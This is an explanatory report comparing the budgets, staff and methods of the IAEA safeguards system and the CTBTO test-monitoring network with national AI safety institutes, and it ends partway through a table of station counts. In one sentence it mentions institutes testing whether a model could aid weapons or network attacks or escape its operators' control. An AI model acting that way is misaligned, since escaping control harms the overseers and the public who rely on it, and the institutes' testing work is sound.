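# Budgets of the IAEA and CTBTO verification bodies compared with AI safety institutes

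## What the nuclear verification bodies and the AI institutes do, and how their money is counted

Two organisations in Vienna check whether states keep their promises about nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to account for the material there. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion. Both do verification, which means using inspection, measurement or monitoring to check that a party is doing what it agreed to do.

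Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has no international body like these. It has government institutes, the oldest dating from late 2023, which test AI models and study their risks. People who want international rules for AI often name the IAEA as a model, so it is useful to know what such an agency costs, how many staff and what equipment it needs, and how the AI institutes compare. Most of the figures are public, but they are easy to misread. Both Vienna bodies add euros and dollars together as if one euro equalled one dollar, the IAEA lists planned work that nobody has yet paid for, and states often pay their dues late.

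### What each kind of body does

The IAEA grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in which he proposed an international agency for nuclear energy. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 nations approved its Statute in October 1956, and the agency officially came into being on 29 July 1957. From the start, its job was both to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to make sure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose.

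Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, inspection and monitoring to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state declares the material it holds, inspectors compare the declaration with what they find, and cameras and seals help monitor it between visits. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, a Japanese research reactor became the first facility under safeguards in 1959, and the first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small reactor in Norway.

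The early rules covered particular reactors and plants. In 1970 the IAEA approved the model for a much broader arrangement, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, according to a tutorial by NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. It covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to conclude one. IAEA inspectors therefore have a legal right of access. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

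The CTBTO is in an odder position, because it serves a treaty that has not taken effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty outlaws all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and it will enter into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of the 44 have no ratification date in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026): China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The states that had signed did not want to wait for the stragglers before building anything. In November 1996 they set up the Preparatory Commission to get the verification system ready in advance and to press for the missing ratifications. (Strictly speaking, the CTBTO proper will exist only once the treaty does. Everyone uses the abbreviation for the Commission anyway, and so does the Commission.)

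The main part of that system is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. Most of the network already works. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but these cannot take place until it enters into force, so for now the CTBTO trains for them. It chose Namibia to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014.

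The AI institutes are much younger. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced theirs in November 2023, around an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. AI models were improving quickly, and governments depended heavily on the companies that built them for information about the dangers. Governments wanted their own technical staff to test models and tell ministers what the models could do. Other governments followed, and in 2024 the European Union opened its AI Office. Unlike most of the others, it also enforces a law, the EU's AI Act.

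"AI safety institute" is used here as a general name for a government body that does this testing, because the official titles keep changing. The British body (the UK institute) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The American body (the US center), part of the Commerce Department, also began as the AI Safety Institute, then became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

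In a typical test, institute staff set a model tasks that would matter if someone misused it or if it escaped its operators' control, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without help. Some of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model. The work takes skilled people and a lot of compute, the computing power used to train, run or test AI models. The institutes mostly get access to models by agreement with the developers. Their tests can show how capable a model is, but they are not verification in the IAEA and CTBTO's sense, which means checking whether a state has kept a promise.

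### The terms in the budgets

Both Vienna bodies get their core funding from assessed contributions, the shares of the budget that member states are obliged to pay. The IAEA's General Conference, where all member states sit, sets each state's share. These contributions, plus small amounts of other income such as interest, fund the IAEA's regular budget, the part that member states approve and fund collectively.

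States can also make extrabudgetary contributions, which are money or goods given voluntarily on top of their assessed share, often for a stated purpose. The CTBTO received voluntary help from 13 states in 2025, plus a large European Union grant. Some of this help is not cash. For example, a government may lend the CTBTO an expert and keep paying the salary, which adds a specialist without changing the CTBTO's budget.

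The IAEA also plans work that its regular budget does not cover. It calls this work "unfunded activities" and must find voluntary money for it. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) includes these activities in its figure for "total resources", so anyone who quotes that figure as the IAEA's income is counting donations that states may never make. The figure also covers a great deal of work unrelated to inspections, such as cancer care and food science. Of the IAEA's six major programmes, only nuclear verification belongs in a comparison with other oversight bodies.

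Operating spending covers recurring costs, chiefly salaries, travel and maintenance. Capital spending buys things that last, such as laboratories, monitoring stations and large computer systems. A single year's capital spending is a poor measure of what the equipment costs. The CTBTO, for example, has kept major equipment at its stations running for longer than planned and put off replacing it, which lowers spending now and raises it later. For AI institutes, the classification of computing costs depends on how they get their compute. Renting it is an operating cost, buying the machines is a capital cost, and borrowing time on a public supercomputer may put the cost entirely in another department's accounts.

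Both Vienna bodies are working under zero nominal growth, so their cash budgets stay the same each year and buy less as prices rise. Under zero real growth, the cash would rise with prices and keep its buying power. The IAEA's secretariat first proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027. Its formula, an inflation forecast plus a correction, produced an increase of 3.8% in each year. Member states agreed on zero nominal growth instead. If prices rise as the formula assumed, the same cash will buy about 7% less in 2027 than in 2025. The CTBTO's member states also chose zero nominal growth for those two years.

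The budget that states approve, the money that a body receives and the money it spends can also differ. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected 84.3% of the dollar part of that year's assessed contributions and 83.5% of the euro part, and only 104 of its 187 member states had paid in full. A year earlier, both collection rates had been above 93%.

An organisation that collects little of its dues in a given year can keep spending by drawing on money from earlier years. About 22% of what the CTBTO spent in 2025 came from its Capital Investment Fund and from funds that run over several years. States had also let it keep 47% of its 2022–2023 cash surplus, mostly to maintain the monitoring network. But reserves run out, and the IAEA has come close to that point. According to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion piece, the United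 States and China have increasingly paid their dues late. Although the IAEA's approved budget had not changed, its Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned in June 2026 that without significant payments soon the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations.

Each national institute is funded by a single government, so there are no disputes over who owes what, but its budget can still be hard to determine. A minister may announce a sum that covers several years, or the institute's funding may be included in a larger department's budget and not listed separately. Dividing a multi-year sum by the number of years gives an average, which may differ from what the institute could spend in any given year.

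### Turning euros and dollars into one number

A fair comparison should use the latest year available for each body and compare approved annual budgets, adding the money received or spent where it differs. The original currency comes first, since that is the figure that was voted on. Dollar equivalents need a single dated market exchange rate, and all of them here use the European Central Bank's reference rate for 4 December 2026, which Knauth's *Währung* (2026), a German news report, gives as €1 to $1.0801 and £0.83413. One pound is therefore worth about $1.295.

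The IAEA and the CTBTO bill their member states partly in dollars and partly in euros because they have costs in both currencies. If the dollar falls against the euro, they still have euros to cover their euro costs. To produce a single total, however, both bodies add the two currencies at a budget rate of €1 to $1, a bookkeeping convention unrelated to the market exchange rate.

Take the CTBTO's budget for 2026, which is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million. At one to one the sum is $139.3 million, and this is the figure that the CTBTO gives the public on its web page *The Organization*. To get the market value, leave the dollar part alone, multiply the euro part by the exchange rate, and add the two:

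$80.6 million + (58.7 million × $1.0801) = $144.0 million

The headline figure is about $4.7 million too low, or 3% of the true value. The choice of exchange-rate date makes a bigger difference. At the rate of $1.1750 per euro given in the ECB's *Euro Foreign Exchange Reference Rates* (2025) for 31 December 2025, the same budget comes to nearly $150 million.

| Exchange rate | Euro part in dollars | CTBTO 2026 budget in dollars |
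|---|---|---|
| €1 = $1.00 (bookkeeping rate) | $58.7 million | $139.3 million |
| €1 = $1.0801 (4 December 2026) | $63.4 million | $144.0 million |
| €1 = $1.1750 (31 December 2025) | $69.0 million | $149.6 million |

The CTBTO has the same dollars and euros in each of these rows, and it can hire the same people in Vienna. A difference of a few percent between two bodies with budgets in different currencies is therefore not worth arguing about, since a change in the exchange rate could erase it within a month.

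The bookkeeping rate also makes zero nominal growth harder to interpret. For 2026 the CTBTO cut the dollar part of its budget by $880,000 and raised the euro part by €880,000. At the bookkeeping rate of one to one, the total is the same as in 2025. At the December 2026 market rate, the swap adds about $70,000. That is a trivial sum, but a larger shift between the currencies could hide a real rise or cut behind an unchanged total.

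For the IAEA, the error runs in the opposite direction. The IAEA publishes its totals in euros but counts each dollar in them as one euro, although a dollar is worth only about 93 euro cents. Converting the whole total to dollars at the market rate therefore gives too high a figure. Because most of the IAEA's spending is in euros, the overstatement is less than 4% at the rate of 4 December 2026.

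## IAEA safeguards: budget, inspectors and laboratories

The IAEA's 2026 regular budget includes €171.4 million for running nuclear verification, which is at most about $185 million at the exchange rate of 4 December 2026. The divisions whose inspectors visit reactors get 40% of the money. The rest pays for instruments, laboratories, computers and the staff in Vienna who assess whether a country's account of its nuclear activities is consistent.

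### From a state's declaration to a yearly conclusion

Safeguards work starts with information from the state. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must keep accounts of its nuclear material, and a national authority sends reports on them to the IAEA in Vienna. The state also provides the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material should enter, be kept and leave.

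The accounting resembles stocktaking in a shop. A plant begins the period with some material, receives more and ships some out. At the end its staff measure what is left. The difference between the books and the stocktake is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Accounting for nuclear material is easy at a power reactor, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that people can count, and none should be missing. A plant that handles plutonium as a powder or a liquid is much harder to check, because some of the material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. If a plant processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 50 kg, which is enough for several bombs. More frequent stocktakes and better measurements reduce the uncertainty but don't eliminate it, so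 the IAEA also installs instruments at these plants that monitor the process as it runs.

Inspectors then check the declaration. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers and use radiation detectors to check what is inside. Spent reactor fuel is hard to verify because it is intensely radioactive, often sits in deep pools, and someone could remove a few rods from an assembly and leave the rest in place. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), in which the IAEA's Department of Safeguards asks governments and other donors for help, lists better equipment for detecting such partial removals as a need.

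Inspectors can't watch every container all year, so before they leave, they seal things that should stay shut and set up cameras where material could move. If the seals are intact and the footage shows nothing odd, they don't have to measure the same material from scratch on the next visit. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". It saves a lot of labour but is easy to lose. After a gap in the record, inspectors must measure everything again, and if they can't get in, they no longer know where the material is.

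Everything described so far concerns sites that the state has declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared material. Its discovery after the 1991 Gulf War led to a stronger set of rules, the additional protocol. States that accept it must tell the IAEA about more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places.

Environmental sampling became routine in the same period. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories look for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium, which are very hard to clean up completely. If a plant has supposedly enriched uranium only to the 4% or 5% that power reactors use, a particle at 60% needs explaining. The samples go to the IAEA's own safeguards laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and to a network of approved laboratories in member states.

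Analysts combine these results with satellite images, trade data and open publications, and the IAEA draws a conclusion for each state once a year. The wording depends on how much the IAEA could check. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. This is its strongest finding, called the "broader conclusion", and a state can get it only with an additional protocol in force. For 61 other states with the protocol, and 31 without it, the conclusion covered only declared material. Eight more states have narrower agreements: India, Israel, Pakistan and the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For these, the conclusion covered only the items or facilities under safeguards.

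The IAEA drew no conclusion for the remaining 15 of the 190 states. These states have little or no nuclear material and still use a simplified arrangement dating from 1974, which its board judged in 2005 to be a weakness in the system. The results for 2025 were similar. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 states again received the broader conclusion, and the evaluation was still under way for 63 others with the additional protocol.

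### How much material matters, and how soon

No inspectorate can trace every missing gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA uses two thresholds. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The timeliness goal is the longest the IAEA wants the diversion of a significant quantity to go undetected, and it depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

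The important isotope in uranium is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium above 20% is classed as highly enriched.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium outside spent fuel | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
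| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Ordinary reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% contains 45 grams of uranium-235 per kilogram, so a significant quantity is about 1,670 kg of fuel, and the IAEA has a year to detect that it is missing. For uranium enriched to 60%, a significant quantity is about 42 kg, and the deadline for detection is one month.

These thresholds largely determine the workload. A country with a dozen power reactors may require less inspection effort than one with a single plant that separates plutonium. The IAEA can also inspect less where it has reached the broader conclusion, because it then has some confidence that the state has no secret plant for processing diverted material.

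The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and people have long argued that they are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. Lowering the thresholds would require more precise measurement at the plants that are already the hardest to check, which would cost more. The cost of "adequate" safeguards therefore depends partly on how much material the IAEA and its members have decided to count as dangerous.

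### What the 2026 budget pays for

Verification is the largest of the IAEA's six programmes, with 39% of the operating money in a regular budget of €442.1 million. The IAEA divides it as follows:

| Use of verification money | Operating budget, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Three divisions that inspect states | €68.6 million |
| Instruments | €25.0 million |
| Computing and communications | €18.2 million |
| Information analysis | €14.4 million |
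| Shared corporate services | €13.5 million |
| Laboratory analysis | €12.6 million |
| Concepts and planning | €9.5 million |
| Management and evaluation | €4.5 million |
| Other verification tasks | €3.2 million |
| Special projects | €1.9 million |
| **Total** | **€171.4 million** |

Instruments, computing and laboratories together take about a third of the safeguards operating budget, nearly as much as the inspection divisions. The regular budget adds only €1.0 million of capital for verification in 2026, all of it for one plant.

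The plant is J-MOX, a large factory at Rokkasho in Japan that will make reactor fuel from a mixture of plutonium and uranium. Its builders started work in 2010 and expect to finish around the end of 2027 or soon after. The IAEA wants its monitoring equipment in place before the plant opens, and puts the cost at €6.4 million for 2026 to 2028. It is €2.4 million short of the €3.4 million it needs for this in 2026, even though J-MOX is the one capital project with regular funding. Another €8.4 million, for maintaining and renewing existing safeguards equipment, has no regular funding.

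The full list of planned work for 2026 looks like this:

€171.4 million (operating) + €1.0 million (capital) + €40.2 million (unfunded operating) + €11.1 million (unfunded capital) = €223.7 million

The regular budget therefore covers 77% of the plan, but only 8% of capital. Donors must also find most of the money for "other verification tasks", which include checking arms control agreements when states ask for it. The regular budget provides €3.2 million for these tasks, and another €5.0 million is unfunded.

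The €223.7 million is the secretariat's own estimate for the work it would like to do, and a body that depends on donations has a reason to keep the list long. Some of the items are hard to dismiss as padding, though. J-MOX, for example, will handle plutonium whether or not the IAEA has detectors there. The figure for 2027 is lower, at €214.2 million, mainly because the unfunded part falls from €51.3 million to €41.7 million.

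The IAEA pays for its retired staff's health insurance year by year and has set nothing aside for the future. Its liability for this insurance, which the annual figures leave out, was €409 million across all its programmes at the end of 2023, close to a full year's regular budget.

### Inspectors, laboratories and donated help

Across the whole agency, salaries and benefits take 74% of the operating budget, while travel and equipment take about 4% each.

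The number of inspectors is harder to establish. In their *Korea Times* column on the IAEA's funding crisis, John Carlson and John Tilemann (2026) mention "some 800 highly trained IAEA inspectors", but that looks too high given the budget. The three inspection divisions have €68.6 million, which would be about €86,000 for each of 800 people, to cover the salary, pension, allowances and travel of an international specialist based in Vienna. If 800 is instead the staff of the entire safeguards department, and 74% of the verification budget goes on pay, as in the agency as a whole, the average cost is about €159,000, which is much more believable. As a rough inference from the budget, 800 is probably a fair figure for the department, and the number of people who regularly carry out inspections is probably a good deal lower.

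Laboratory analysis gets €12.6 million. That sum buys a good deal less than the whole laboratory system, because laboratories in the partner network belong to member states, which pay for their buildings and much of their equipment. Among the needs that the IAEA lists are replacements for critical instruments, more capacity in the existing network and the approval of new laboratories. It also wants better ways of telling the age of uranium and plutonium particles, meaning the time since someone last purified the material. If a state blames a particle on work that it did in the 1980s, age is a good way to test the story. (Seibersdorf also has IAEA laboratories for farming, health and other work. Their costs belong to other programmes.)

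A large share of the outside help comes through national support programmes. The IAEA lists 24, run by 23 states and the European Commission. Typically, a national laboratory develops a detector or trains inspectors, and its own government pays. The cost is recorded in that government's accounts, and the IAEA's list gives no monetary value for the support. Calculating the full cost of safeguards would therefore require accounts from all 23 states and the Commission.

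OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, a record of how the US government apportions its funds, lists $95 million for the IAEA. This State Department account holds voluntary funding, separate from the assessed US share. At the December 2026 exchange rate, the $95 million is about €88 million, more than the unfunded part of the 2026 verification plan. But it supports the IAEA's work in general, including nuclear security and development projects, so not all of it should be counted as safeguards spending.

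The department wants steadier donations, so it is asking governments to commit to particular areas, such as training or laboratories, for longer periods. It is also exploring a fund that could accept money, services or equipment from private companies. Some of those companies would presumably come from the nuclear industry, which the department inspects, so the fund's terms would need to guard against conflicts of interest.

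### The cost of a site and of a visit

The IAEA's verification budget of €171.4 million in 2024 works out to roughly €132,000 for each of the more than 1,300 sites the agency covered, or roughly €57,000 for each of its more than 3,000 field activities. The budget was exactly the same in 2025, but the number of activities fell to just under 3,000, so the cost per activity rose very slightly.

Both averages depend on which costs they include. The IAEA budgets for most of its general administration, €94.6 million in 2026, under a separate programme. A body that did only safeguards would still need lawyers, accountants and a building. If the IAEA divided these administrative costs among its programmes in proportion to their size, verification's share would be about half, or €47.5 million.

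| Costs included | Total | Per site | Per field activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three inspection divisions only | €68.6 million | €53,000 | €23,000 |
| Verification operating budget | €171.4 million | €132,000 | €57,000 |
| The same, plus a share of administration | €218.9 million | €168,000 | €73,000 |
| All planned verification work, funded or not | €223.7 million | €172,000 | €75,000 |

A field activity costs between €23,000 and €75,000, depending on whether the figure covers only the visit or the whole system that makes the visit useful. None of these rows includes the detectors and experts that governments supply free, or what plant operators and national authorities spend on accounting for nuclear material.

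The averages also cover very different kinds of site. Many of the 1,300 are "locations outside facilities", which hold small amounts of material and need little attention. Plants that handle plutonium in bulk are at the other extreme. J-MOX needs €3.4 million of equipment in a single year, before it has made any fuel, which is about 26 times the average site's €132,000 share of the operating budget. An estimate for data centres based on that average should therefore account for which kind of site a data centre resembles.

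The averages are also a poor guide to the cost of one more visit. A department that already has trained staff, working laboratories and a secure computer system can add a routine inspection for little more than the cost of travel and staff time, and it saves just as little by cancelling one. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), the IAEA used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, a year in which it lost access to some of the most sensitive sites it covers.

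### From zero growth to a cash shortage

The practice of holding the budget flat goes back about four decades. According to Carlson and Tilemann, the main Western contributors to international organisations began consulting one another in the 1960s on how to restrain costs as membership grew, and became known as the Geneva Group. In the 1980s the group began pressing for zero real growth across the United Nations system, regardless of what each body did, and later for zero nominal growth. At 2% inflation, a budget frozen for ten years loses 18% of its buying power.

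Meanwhile, the IAEA's work grew as it gained members and took on demanding inspections in Iraq and then in Iran. Governments that had insisted on a flat budget made up some of the difference with voluntary contributions, and the United States became a major donor. This suited the donors, who could hold down their compulsory dues and still fund the programmes they cared about, but the agency had to plan a good part of its work around voluntary contributions.

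Voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the IAEA's total revenue in 2025, according to the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries that spoke jointly with China. That was about €246 million out of €708.2 million, and 5.1% less than the year before. The group warned that relying on this money could harm the agency's independence and effectiveness.

Members have made exceptions, such as approving a revised 2023 budget to offset part of that year's high inflation. The IAEA still ran short of cash in 2023 because members were slow to pay, and it recovered in 2024 when payments came in. By May 2026, the problem had returned on a larger scale, and members owed €124.2 million in regular budget contributions. The European Union called the increase unprecedented and described the sum as nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. It is actually 28%, or more than three months of regular spending.

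In June Grossi told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). The United States and China together owe 45% of the budget, or about $213 million on the 2026 assessment, so the agency has trouble as soon as either is late.

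A member that pays late faces little penalty. It loses its vote, including on the budget, only once it is more than two years in arrears. The secretariat has proposed enlarging the Working Capital Fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, which is about €37 million, or one month's spending. The larger fund would help when a payment arrives a few weeks late, but it would cover less than a third of what members owed in May.

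Mid-August passed without a shutdown. IAEA inspectors were working in Iran in mid-September, so either some money had arrived or the agency had put off other spending. Carlson and Tilemann still described the financial crisis as ongoing that month. In October, Stricker (2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* about reported US limits on funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies that the State Department itself credits with advancing US security.

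### Is the IAEA short of money?

The IAEA argues that its safeguards workload is growing while its budget has not grown. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards rises every year, and it would rise much more if the countries that have pledged to triple nuclear power capacity did so. The agency will also have to safeguard a deep repository for spent fuel in Finland, small reactors, and reactors on ships or floating platforms, where the nuclear material moves around. Safeguards agreements legally require inspections, so the IAEA cannot drop them when prices rise.

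IAEA members turned down the agency's original proposal for budget increases of 3.8% a year, which would have added €16.8 million in 2026 and €34.2 million in 2027, or €51.0 million over the two years. Verification would have gained about €20 million of this if it had received its usual share. The secretariat has found €4.4 million of savings across the whole agency for the same period, less than a tenth of the €51.0 million.

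The governments that fund the IAEA also have reasons to resist a bigger budget. Their own finances are tight, and a guaranteed rise for inflation gives an organisation little reason to drop work that no longer matters. Four years of clean-up and automation can sometimes replace a budget increase, and the IAEA is looking to artificial intelligence and simpler procedures to save staff time. The auditors gave its 2025 accounts a clean opinion, and the European Union called its overall financial health stable, apart from the arrears. On this view, the pressing problem is late payment, which a bigger budget would not fix and might only make worse by increasing the arrears.

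In the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), European governments said that repeated zero nominal growth means real cuts, that it cannot continue without affecting the IAEA's work, and that safeguards will probably need more money. They nevertheless supported zero nominal growth for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus" and asked for more savings.

The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, also thinks the budget is too low, but it wants the agency to give the promotion of peaceful nuclear technology as much weight as safeguards and safety. Many of its members joined the IAEA for help with cancer treatment, farming or electricity. They see an increase for inspectors alone as paying more for a service that mainly reassures other countries. Verification already takes the largest share of the budget, so anyone who wants to expand it has to persuade these countries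 as well as the largest contributors.

The gaps in the IAEA's yearly safeguards conclusions have causes other than money: outdated agreements with small states, material in Ukraine that inspectors cannot reach because of the war, and Iran. The IAEA says it has kept its safeguards work effective despite the strain. This partly supports the position of the states that fund the agency.

But the number of conclusions would be slow to reveal underfunding, because the IAEA could go on issuing the same conclusions on weaker evidence. The early signs would be cameras past their replacement date, longer waits for laboratory results and fewer people to follow up anything unusual. The unfunded equipment in the 2026 plan is the best evidence that this decline has begun. That evidence would be stronger if the IAEA published how often it missed a timeliness goal for lack of staff or instruments. The record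 supports only the more modest claim that the regular budget does not cover the system's upkeep and that donors decide how much of the gap to fill.

### Iran: inspectors without access

Money had little to do with the IAEA's most serious failure to verify. In June 2025, inspectors cancelled a visit to a new enrichment plant in Isfahan, which Iran had only just told them about, when Israel began bombing Iran on the day they were due there. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

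Inspectors regained some access for a while. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November Iran was letting inspectors into almost all the facilities in Tehran that the attacks had not affected. The bombed sites stayed closed. Then the fighting resumed, and in February 2026 the IAEA stopped all field work in the country.

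Inspectors returned to one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, around the start of June and again in mid-September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, so it is about the least worrying nuclear site in Iran. The IAEA (2026) reports that it has lost continuity of knowledge of the material Iran had declared at the bombed facilities.

That material includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. This fits Grossi's warning, as Liechtenstein reports it, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Grossi added that this does not mean Iran has a bomb. IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to check such material every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not been able to verify it for 17 months.

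Iran says it remains committed to safeguards and will resume them fully when legal and practical conditions allow. It argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurance that what inspectors learn will stay confidential. The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that it can send inspectors back at short notice. On 18 November, Grossi said that without information and access the agency would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted material (Azernews, *Grossi*, 2026).

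A larger budget would not remove any of these obstacles. If Iran reopens the sites, though, the IAEA will also need money. Because the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge, inspectors cannot just check their seals and collect the camera footage. They will have to find the uranium, some of which may be under rubble, and measure it all again.

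## The CTBTO monitoring network: budget, staff and stations

IAEA inspectors can verify very little at a site they cannot enter. The CTBTO depends less on access, because a nuclear explosion produces vibrations, sound and sometimes radioactive gas that sensors in other countries can detect. It has an annual budget of $139.3 million and had 325 staff at the end of 2025. Most of its monitoring stations are finished, but many are getting old, and its main financial problem now is paying to replace their equipment.

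### From the sensor to the analyst

The planned network includes 170 seismic stations to record vibrations from underground explosions. The 50 primary stations send data to Vienna continuously, while the 120 auxiliary stations send it on request. Earthquakes cause similar vibrations, but analysts can usually tell the two apart because they produce different mixes of waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other.

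Sound can travel thousands of kilometres through the sea with little loss, so 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover the world's oceans. Six use hydrophones (underwater microphones) arranged in triangles about two kilometres wide. A sound reaches one hydrophone slightly before the others, and the delay shows which direction it came from. The other five are seismic stations near the coast, which record the sound after it hits land. The network also has 60 infrasound stations, which detect explosions in the atmosphere by recording sound too low for people to hear.

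Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from the 80 radionuclide stations, which collect particles from the air. Forty of them are also due to have detectors for xenon, a gas that can seep up through rock after an underground test. The 16 laboratories analyse samples from these stations.

The data travel to the International Data Centre in Vienna over a closed network of satellite, mobile, internet and land links. According to the CTBTO, the network carried an average of only 36 gigabytes a day in 2025, including data sent from Vienna to member states. The links were available 96.6% of the time that year, below the target of 99.5%, largely because of long power cuts and maintenance at some stations.

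At the data centre, software looks for signals at several stations that could have come from one event, then estimates where and when it happened. Analysts check the results and issue a Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 2025 a working group of member states agreed that the analysts should start from the output of NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, instead of that of the older software. Member states get both the raw data and the analysis, and the treaty leaves it to them, not the CTBTO, to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

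Once the treaty is in force, states can also request an on-site inspection if the data look suspicious. A team would search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion and evidence of who was responsible.

### North Korea's test of 12 February 2013

North Korea is the only country to have tested nuclear weapons this century. Its third test shows how the different sensors work together and how long each kind takes to detect a test.

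The CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) gives the time of the event as 02:57:51 UTC and its magnitude as 4.9. Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded it. According to a CTBTO (2013) press release, member states received the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Analysts worked around the clock and issued the reviewed bulletin about 38 hours after the explosion, well within the treaty's deadline. They narrowed the location to an area of 181 square kilometres.

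So far the CTBTO had good evidence of an explosion, but none that it was nuclear. A month later its radionuclide stations had still found nothing. On 8 and 9 April, air samples from Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km from the test site, contained unusual amounts of two forms of xenon (Japan Atomic Energy Agency, *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*).

The two forms of xenon decay at different rates, so their ratio indicates how long ago they were produced. The ratio indicated nuclear fission more than 50 days before the detection, and the test had taken place 55 days before. Weather data showed that the wind could have carried the gas from the test site, but the CTBTO was still trying to rule out a reactor as the source. An on-site inspection might have settled the question, but the treaty was not in force, and North Korea has not signed it.

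Xyoli Pérez Campos, who directs the CTBTO's monitoring division, compared all six North Korean tests in a talk. The figures below come from Pérez Campos (2025), in *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*:

| Test | Magnitude | Facilities installed | Stations that detected it | Area of estimated location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 180 | 22 | 880 km² |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 252 | 61 | 265 km² |
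| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 286 | 96 | 181 km² |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 301 | 102 | 193 km² |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 302 | 108 | 153 km² |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 304 | 134 | 109 km² |

The area shrank by a factor of eight between 2006 and 2017. More stations and bigger explosions both helped, and the data in the table aren't enough to fully separate their effects. The fairest comparison is between February 2013 and January 2016, because those explosions were nearly the same size. The network had 15 more facilities by 2016, yet the area was slightly larger. The last few stations seem to have added little for a test site that already had plenty of sensors within range. They may matter far more for a small explosion in a remote place.

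Radioactive evidence is much less dependable. A station in Canada detected xenon two weeks after the 2006 test, but the network found nothing after the 2009 and 2017 tests. The 2017 test was the largest of the six, so a bigger explosion does not guarantee a leak.

Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, says the network can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more anywhere, NBC Namibia reports. An explosion of 500 tons has about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

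### Stations built, and the cost since 1997

By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, which means that they had met its technical requirements.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified | Installed but not certified | Not yet installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 4 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 3 |
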